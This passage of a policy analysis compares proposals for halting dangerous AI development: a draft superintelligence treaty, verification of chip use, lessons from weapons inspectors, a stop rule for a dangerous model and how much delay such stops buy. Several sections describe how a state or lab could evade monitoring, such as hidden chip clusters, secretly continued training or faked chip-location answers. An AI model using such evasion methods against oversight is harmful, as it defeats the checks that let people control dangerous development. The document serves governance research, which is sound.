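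The draft does not make clear whether a Council member could use its veto during the thirty days. If it could, the emergency power would be of very little use.

Under the consensus rule, a government that wanted weaker limits could also block updates to them, because an unchanged limit becomes looser in practice each time training methods improve. The drafters do not discuss this bias, though they see it as an advantage that the rule prevents a government from relaxing the limits on its own.

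### Why both must join, and what happens to everyone else

If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped together but let others continue, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Neither government has much reason to stop without the other, and together they have enough influence to bring in most of the world.

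Taiwan is an awkward case because of TSMC. The drafters suggest copying the approach used for nuclear weapons, where Taiwan accepts international inspections under an arrangement with the United States even though it does not belong to the main nuclear treaty.

A country that did not join the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines for making them. Members would also need authorisation to sell it other fairly advanced chips, including types that go into ordinary electronics. Its companies could still rent monitored computing power in member countries, though members could end that access. If the country tried to build superintelligence, members could sabotage or bomb its data centres.

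Leaving would be hardly any easier. A member would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards. For a country that wants an AI industry, membership would be only formally voluntary.

### Following one suspected violation

Suppose an American satellite detects unusual heat from a disused aluminium smelter in a third member country. A smelter would be a good place to hide a data centre because it already has heavy power lines. Analysts suspect that it contains 10,000 H100s. The chips alone would draw about 7 megawatts.

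Washington first puts the question to the other government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to answer. If the answer is unconvincing, Washington asks the Council for a challenge inspection, a visit to a site that the country has not declared. If the Council agrees, the government must open the smelter within 24 hours. Officials can watch the site in the meantime and search vehicles that leave it. The inspectors must be acceptable to both countries.

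If the Council agreed at once, this would take about six days. The hidden chips could meanwhile carry out:

10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 518,400 seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ operations

That is five times the banned amount but only a twentieth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so the low training limit allows for some delay. Washington could save several days by going straight to the Council.

If the inspectors found the chips, the Council could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up the hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to airstrikes.

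The procedure works much less well if the smelter is in China, which can refuse the inspection because it is a Council member. But any member with credible evidence can take Protective Actions without the Council's permission, so the United States could still bomb the smelter. A member should normally try sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council first, and it must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but the attacker can veto any criticism.

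The draft also commits members not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to keep this promise if the other strikes its territory.

The drafters took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a better rule for blocking them. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member council vote to stop it within 12 hours, so the suspected country cannot block it alone. A similar rule would make the AI agreement much stronger, though the United States and China might then refuse to join.

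### Proposals that leave more to national regulators

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed other treaty proposals before recommending their own. The proposals would begin regulating training at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some have several levels. Tolga Bilge's, for example, would reserve training above 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

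Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty under which a lab could train a large model as long as the risk stayed acceptable. National AI safety institutes would choose the threshold and examine models during development, with access to their inner workings. If they judged a model too dangerous, its government would have to make the lab pause. Accredited private firms would audit the lab's security and management.

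A conditional pause would restrict AI development much less than a general ban, because safe models could go ahead. But it depends on tests that Britain's own institute says cannot certify a model as safe. Its effect would also depend on who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Luca Righetti, who wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to show that their models are safe. Few large models could continue if labs had to prove safety, so the treaty would come close to a ban. But if the institutes had to prove danger, many models would probably be on sale before a trial finished, which is the problem Anthropic described with its biology tests.

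The institutes would also need new powers, since the American and British ones still rely on the labs' consent. Each would probably get deep access only to models from its own country, so the others would have to trust its results. China has no official institute, although researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that do similar work.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) would leave even more to governments. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, they propose an International AI Organization that certifies countries instead of labs. It would check whether a country had adopted minimum safety rules and could enforce them. Each country's regulator would license its labs, perhaps for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Members would refuse AI products from countries without a certificate and withhold chips from them.

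Aviation works similarly. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's regulators fall short of international safety standards. Trager and colleagues would also consider making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments would then not need the political will to punish each offender, because the penalty would already be in their law.

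| | Draft superintelligence agreement | Conditional treaty | Certification of countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of the threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ operations | Audits, at a level the institutes choose | Licence, for example above 10²⁴ |
| Who judges a model | Technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | National safety institutes | National regulators |
| Who checks governments | Technical body and rival intelligence services | Possibly an international inspectorate | International AI Organization |
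| Main penalty | Loss of chips, sanctions, force | Left to governments | Loss of trade |
| Military AI | Included | Included, ideally | Excluded |

Certification seems the easiest of the three for governments to accept, since foreign inspectors would rarely need to enter a lab. Its penalty would work well on a small country that depends on trade but badly on the United States, because other members would have to give up the American models and chips that their own companies use. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the system might break down if a key market left.

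### What inspectors could check now

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance if either might use all the resources of a state to cheat. Inspectors could begin at once with simple methods, such as visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that no chips are removed. They could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers.

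Seeing what the chips are doing is much harder. One approach, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, is for the operator to keep a record of every job. Inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs to see whether the record is true, and then work out whether the unexplained time is enough for a banned run. A centre with 10,000 H100s can do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. To rule out a run of 10²⁴, the operator must account for at least this share of the time:

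1 − (10²⁴ ÷ 2.6 × 10²⁵) ≈ 96%

If the lab spread the same run over a year, it would need only 0.3% of the centre's capacity, so the records would have to be 99.7% complete. To repeat secret jobs, inspectors would also need a computer centre that both governments trust, and none exists yet.

A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights, while a chatbot's answer is only a little text. If each update for a large model is 200 gigabytes and training needs 100,000 of them, the exchanges alone would take about five years over a connection of one gigabit a second. A written answer would take a fraction of a second.

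Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. Their example is groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow ones outside. But under the draft agreement's low limit, one such group could complete a banned run alone in about three months. If researchers found a way to exchange updates a hundredth as often, the five years would also shrink to less than three weeks, which is why the draft restricts that research.

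Other tools need years of development. A chip could prove its location by answering signals from several servers, but a government that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers. A tamper-proof processor attached to each chip could check the chip's work without revealing the details. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years for built-in safeguards that could resist attacks by a state.

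Mauricio Baker and colleagues reached a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six approaches to verification, which use security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and people such as whistleblowers. The approaches are largely independent, so if one failed, another might still detect cheating. Engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

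The draft makes owners switch off any AI chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. If the treaty were signed before the tools for verifying chip use were ready, it could shut down many ordinary AI services that its drafters want to keep.

### Lessons from weapons inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The staff and budget figures below are approximate.

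| | IAEA | OPCW | Biological Weapons Convention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 2,500, including those on nuclear power and medicine | 500 | A support unit of about four |
| Yearly budget | €400 million | €80 million | $2 million |
| Inspection rights | Regular visits to declared sites; wider access in countries that accept an extra protocol | Regular visits to declared sites; challenge inspections elsewhere | None |
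| If a member cheats | Board reports it to the UN Security Council | Members can suspend its rights, recommend sanctions or go to the UN | Another member can complain to the Security Council |

The destruction of declared chemical weapons is a clear success. Governments declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and OPCW inspectors confirmed in 2023 that all of it had been destroyed. The inspectors had large, identifiable stockpiles to count, and most of the owners wanted to get rid of them.

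The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, shows how badly a treaty can fail without inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments were suspicious but had no right to visit the plant, and Russia's president did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

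Governments later spent six years negotiating inspections for the convention. The United States rejected the result in 2001, arguing that inspectors would expose company and defence secrets without catching cheats. AI labs would probably raise the same objection.

Enforcing the draft agreement's chip rules would resemble the work of the IAEA and OPCW, because inspectors can count chips and seal a building. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The limits on research are closer to the biological case, where a small team may be doing the forbidden work in an ordinary building. It would be a mistake to expect both halves of the agreement to be equally successful.

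Even good inspectors depend on governments to act on what they find. In 1992 the IAEA found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match the evidence. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the nuclear treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. The draft superintelligence agreement would have the same weakness, since its technical body would have no forces of its own and would rely on the United States and China for money and enforcement.

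### Do treaties change what governments do?

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (PNAS, 2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian issues, shipping and security mostly did not.

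Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature of treaty design that seemed able to improve results in the less successful fields. This favours an agreement with penalties over another set of promises. Trager et al. and Scholefield et al. both use the finding to argue for trade incentives.

The evidence for that further step is weaker. A trade treaty gives its members something they already want, while an AI treaty would ask them to give up something valuable, so adding trade penalties would not necessarily make it work like a trade treaty. The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging comparison, because its trade sanctions served an environmental goal.

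### From first talks to first inspection

Arms-control treaties usually take years to produce an inspection:

| Treaty | Talks began | First inspections | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1981 | 1988 | 7 |
| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons | 1982 | 1995 | 13 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1997 | 17 |
| New START, its successor to START I | 2009 | 2011 | 2 |

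The midpoint is about ten years. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, a limit set at the start of such talks would be about 59,000 times (3¹⁰) looser by the first inspection.

New START was quick because American and Russian inspectors already knew the work. Syria is an even better example. In September 2013 the United States and Russia agreed that Syria would give up its chemical weapons, and an OPCW team arrived in Damascus 17 days later because the organisation already had trained inspectors. But Syria later turned out to have hidden part of its programme.

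Governments could therefore save a lot of time by training inspectors and testing their equipment before they agree on any limits. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar order. Their plan would start with declarations, secure contacts and advance notice of large training runs, and add binding limits only in the later stages. The US-China dialogue has made a small start on the contacts.

### Objections and replies

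Critics could object that the agreement takes too much sovereignty from its members. The drafters reply that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, and that members would gain security and supervised access to chips. The agreement also leaves the chips privately owned. This is a reasonable answer for the two Council members, which can block any change. It is less convincing for the other members. France or India, for example, could recommend an amendment but could not stop one, because amendments take effect for everyone once the Council agrees.

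The risk that inspections will expose secrets is serious for both companies and armies. Under the draft, inspectors could not take data out of a training facility, and military sites could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. But the technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French lab would therefore have to show its training code to a body that shares information with its two strongest competitors. The draft would be fairer if the technical body reported only violations and kept the code confidential.

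Some people who want a halt think the plan is too slow and leaves too many chips in existence. A government that broke the agreement could start a large training run within days, but if its chips had been destroyed, it might need ten years or more. Scher and colleagues reply that destroying the chips would deprive people of the benefits of existing AI, and that close monitoring and a willingness to intervene should be enough. They also suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could shut down the other's chips, though neither military is likely to accept this.

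The agreement would also concentrate power. Governments would track researchers and control most of the world's computing power, and an authoritarian leader could abuse both powers. The drafters answer that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. To prevent abuse, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control. Their comparison is fair if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away or never arrives, the agreement would have given two governments a great deal of power to prevent something that was not imminent.

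## One rule for stopping a dangerous model, tried with each implementer

The draft superintelligence agreement bans large training runs outright, while the stop rule applies only once a model crosses a danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is the ability to break into a power company's network without human help, and a lab in San Francisco has just trained a model for internal research that may be able to do this.

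Somebody has to test the model, report the result, decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, compel the lab to stop, check that it has stopped, and decide when it may restart.

### Where each chain breaks

The row for the licensed assessor describes a proposal in the FRONTIER Act's July text, and the row for the treaty body describes one in the draft agreement. The other rows describe existing arrangements, except for the two marked otherwise.

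| Implementer | Test | Report | Decide | Compel | Check | Restart | Where the chain breaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab leadership | Own staff | Staff to chief executive | Chief executive | Direct order | Own monitoring; METR at Anthropic | Chief executive | Deciding: the lab bears the cost of stopping |
| Funder | Grantees | Grantees to funder | Funder | Withholding money | Audits of grantees | Funder | Compelling: labs do not need the grants |
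| Licensed assessor | Assessor | Assessor to lab and government | Commerce Secretary | Suspension order | Assessor | Automatic when the order expires | Deciding: only an imminent danger counts |
| US state | Lab | Lab to state office | Nobody, short of a court | Lawsuit | Yearly auditor (Illinois, from 2028) | Court | Deciding |
| US executive branch | CAISI, if the lab agrees | Lab, if it chooses | Commerce Secretary | Export licence letter | No routine check | Commerce Secretary | Compelling: the letter covers foreigners' access, not training |
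| EU AI Office | Lab or the Office | Lab | Commission | Article 93 measures, fines | Office or outside experts | Commission | Compelling: little hold on internal models |
| China's internet regulator | Company, then officials | Company | Regulator | Suspending a public service | Inspections | Regulator | Testing: barely covers catastrophic risk |
| Existing international bodies | National institutes, if labs agree | Governments (US-China channel planned) | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Deciding |
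| Treaty body | Inspectors, who mainly measure computing power | Governments | Executive Council | Member governments | Inspectors | Council, by consensus | Deciding: Washington or Beijing can block |

Reporting is weaker than its column suggests. A worrying test result would probably not count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53 because it has not hurt anyone, so the 15-day reporting deadline would not apply. The state would learn about the model only from the lab's next quarterly summary of internal risks, and by then a competitor might have a similar model.

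A rough calculation shows why it pays to work on the worst step. Suppose five of the steps each work 90% of the time, but deciding works only 30% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the whole rule works:

0.9⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 18% of the time

Improving the tests from 90% to 99% would raise this to only 19%, while improving the decision from 30% to 60% would double it to 35%. Funders and testing institutes can most easily help with tests, but better tests won't help a state office much if it has no power to decide anything.

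The conditions for restarting get the least attention, although they determine how long a stop lasts. Final orders under the FRONTIER Act lapse unless the Commerce Secretary renews them, so doubt favours the lab. Under the draft agreement, doubt prolongs the halt, because the limits stay until Washington and Beijing both agree to relax them. A stop rule should state in advance what evidence ends the stop. Otherwise, a lab will have to negotiate that while losing money every day.

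### How much delay a stop can buy

Even a perfectly enforced stop has a limited effect if it covers only some developers. Let T be the length of the stop. Let L be the implementer's lead, meaning how much later the nearest developer it cannot bind would reach the same capability. If that developer keeps its pace, the stop delays the capability's first appearance anywhere in the world by at most:

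min(T, L)

Suppose a lab would reach the threshold in March and its closest rival in June. If the lab stops for six months, it gets there in September, but the rival still gets there in June, so the world gains three months. If the rival was already ahead, L is zero and the stop delays nothing.

For one lab acting alone, L is short. Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and lists it with each model's release date. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model from another lab to pass it in Epoch's table, 103 days later. OpenAI overtook Gemini 3 Pro after 23 days, though by less than the scores' margin of error. Three months is therefore a fairly generous assumption for a single lab, and it matches Amodei's remark that the gap is rarely more than a few months.

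If all US labs stopped, their closest competitor would probably be Chinese. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, can indicate how far behind that competitor is, because the strongest ones in Epoch's table come from Chinese labs. Epoch found that since January 2026 open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months.

This substitute has several weaknesses. Epoch published the estimate in May. It compares released models, so it misses any lead a lab holds in secret. A Chinese lab could also keep a better model closed. The lag also depends on the capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which is more relevant to an attack on a power company.

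The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a gap measured at four months would really be nearly eight. But the post also warns that private testers may run Chinese models through outside providers that degrade their performance, which would exaggerate the gap.

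The best available figure for a stop by both the United States and China is a rough estimate by Scher and colleagues that the next developer would need a couple of years. Nobody appears to have estimated L for a stop by all major states, so the table's five-year figure is invented.

| Who stops | Assumed lead, L | Delay from a six-week stop | Delay from a six-month stop | Delay from a three-year stop |
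| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One leading lab | 3 months | 6 weeks | 3 months | 3 months |
| All US labs, low estimate | 4 months | 6 weeks | 4 months | 4 months |
| All US labs, high estimate | 8 months | 6 weeks | 6 months | 8 months |
| The United States and China | 2 years | 6 weeks | 6 months | 2 years |
| All major states | 5 years | 6 weeks | 6 months | 3 years |

If a lab such as Anthropic is in the lead, a six-week stop by that lab alone could gain as much time as one under a treaty. Extending a three-year stop from one lab to every US lab gains only one to five more months, and including China gains another 16 to 20.

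The reach an implementer needs therefore depends on how long the problem takes to fix. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, long enough to repair its test environments. If making a model safe takes years of new research, no national regulator has enough reach.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the first appearance of a capability, so it ignores the harm that the stopped model itself might have done. Suppose an unsafe model has a 2% chance each month of causing a serious accident. A six-month stop avoids this chance of at least one accident:

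1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%

The lab avoids this risk by stopping, even if a rival builds a similar model three months later. The rival's model brings its own risk, but having one dangerous model is still better than having two. This is a good argument for a lab to stop even if its rivals don't, and the formula leaves it out.

It also leaves out what people do with the time. If the engineers Anthropic moved to safety work during its delay find a better safeguard and publish it, the rival's model could be safer too, whereas a lab gains much less by simply waiting.

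Each stop uses up some of a lab's lead. A lab with a three-month lead has about six weeks left after a six-week stop, and none after a second. If it stops for six months instead, it falls three months behind, and its next stop will delay nothing. A lab that can make only one long pause has some reason to save it for a more dangerous model, though it cannot know in advance which model that will be.

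Rivals may not keep their pace, as the formula assumes. A competitor that trains on the leader's answers loses a source of data if the leader withdraws its model, which lengthens L. But the competitor may also win over customers, investors and researchers. If it works 25% faster as a result, a lead of four months shrinks to:

4 ÷ 1.25 = 3.2 months

Evasion can shorten the delay much more. Suppose a lab is two months of normal work from the threshold when a three-year stop begins, and it secretly continues at a quarter of its usual speed. It will finish in eight months, so the stop delays the capability by only six.

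For some dangers, when a capability becomes widely available matters more than when it first appears. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 per release. A few governments can monitor a capability that exists in one closed lab, but not everyone who downloads a model.

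### Combining implementers

Every row in the first table has a step that fails, so a working stop rule would need several implementers, and something can be lost at each handover between them.

California's SB 53 makes a lab's own safety framework enforceable, but the lab can still weaken it. A legislature could require a six-month wait before any weaker version takes effect, so a lab that changed its mind when a model crossed the threshold would still be bound by the old version for those six months.

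Hadfield and her co-authors proposed a model registry that would involve labs, a government office and commercial buyers. If one lab discovered that its model could break into power networks and disclosed this to the registry, officials could suspend similar models whose developers had not yet tested for that ability. Hadfield suggests that a buyer's software might check a model's registration every time it sends the model a request, so a suspension could take effect almost immediately.

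This design is good at compelling compliance, which most implementers do poorly, but it works only if buyers check for compliance, and criminals would not.

A treaty carried out by national regulators would have much greater reach, because these officials know their own law, speak the language and can get a warrant to enter a building. Under the draft agreement, members' police and intelligence agencies would help find hidden chips, so the treaty's technical body would have to rely partly on what these agencies chose to tell it.

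The handover to national regulators could also weaken the threshold. Each government would have to turn the treaty's wording into national rules, and would benefit from giving its own labs a lenient version. If nine countries stop a model at the agreed level and the tenth allows twice the risk, labs will want to train in the tenth. The countries could reduce this problem by requiring a second country to repeat the tests on a saved copy of the model, as long as labs accept foreign testers.

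When testers and enforcers are separate, the reasons for a decision can get lost, as happened with the order against Claude Fable 5. Testers should give enforcers their full report, and enforcers should name the finding behind any order. The lab would then know what to fix, and the testers would know what to check before a restart.

### Plans sorted by who will act

All of these combinations depend on someone wanting to use them. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts plans by who is willing to act. Plan A needs enough governments for a strong international agreement, Plan B needs the US government, and Plan C needs only the leading lab. Plan D is for a small group of concerned employees at a lab that is mostly unwilling to act.

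The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a related proposal in July 2026. Its essay, *AI 2040*, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It uses the same four letters, with somewhat different meanings, and adds a fifth plan. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, summarises them, and each changes the delay formula in a different way:

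- Plan A is a slowdown agreed with China, with joint control over chips and audits of data centres. It brings the nearest rivals within reach, which lengthens L.
- Plan B is to sabotage other countries' projects. This also lengthens L, but it risks a war.
- Plan C is for the leader to spend its lead on safety, so the delay cannot exceed L.
- Plan D is to race, which makes T zero.
- Plan S is to shut everything down, so T has no fixed end.

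The essay predicts that, without a slowdown, extremely rapid progress will begin around 2030, so its Plan A would delay that progress by about ten years. Under the formula, L would also have to be at least ten years. If another country could catch up in two years, a deal between the United States and China would not be enough, and the two governments would have to restrain everyone else as well.

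Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime with China the linchpin of the plan. In its scenario, American analysts keep insisting that China would continue its research if the United States slowed down alone.

Some critics doubt that either government would sign such a deal. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, finds the scenario implausible because he does not believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. If he is right, a ten-year slowdown would do a lot of harm for little benefit. Tom Davidson, a researcher, worries that chips would pile up during a slowdown and make progress dangerously fast if the deal collapsed. Part of the essay's answer is to give each side the ability to destroy the other's computing power, which might deter cheating but would be frightening to rely on.

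People who want to slow AI development also disagree with one another. Nate Soares, who leads the institute behind the draft superintelligence agreement, doubts that Plan A would work as written and prefers Plan S. The essay is sympathetic to a shutdown but argues that it would be unstable and hard to win support for. Greenblatt considers Plan A unlikely to happen but still worth pursuing, because even a poor version would provide verification and much more openness about research. His argument is persuasive because even incomplete inspections could catch some violations.

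### Whom the public trusts

Governments are more likely to act if voters want them to, and most American voters do. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of US adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% chose to stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down.

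CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. This is compatible with the Quinnipiac result, because the Quinnipiac option described a temporary stop with a condition for ending it. The stop rule is even milder because it applies only to models that fail a test.

Americans have much less confidence in the people who would carry out such a rule. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of 5,119 adults surveyed in February had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In an AP-NORC poll covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026),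 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

One question was about regulating effectively and the other about behaving responsibly, so the answers do not show that the public trusts companies more than the government. In the September CBS poll, people tended to doubt that companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves and wanted companies and government to share the job. Support for independent standards suggests that licensed assessors might be popular, though the pollsters did not ask who should set or enforce the standards.

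International bodies have some public support. When the Future of Life Institute polled Americans on who should determine the course of advanced AI (*Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*), international scientific organisations came first and national government agencies a very close second. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, so this result needs confirmation from a neutral pollster.

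People outside the United States tend to trust nearby governments more than distant ones. A 2025 survey of 25 countries found that a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, according to IT-Online. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covers the same survey, reports medians of 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Only 13% of Americans trusted China.

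These figures weaken the case for the draft superintelligence agreement, which would put the United States and China in charge, but are more encouraging for a treaty carried out by national regulators. A country's public would probably accept a stop order from its own regulator more readily than one from Washington or Beijing, even if both enforced the same threshold.
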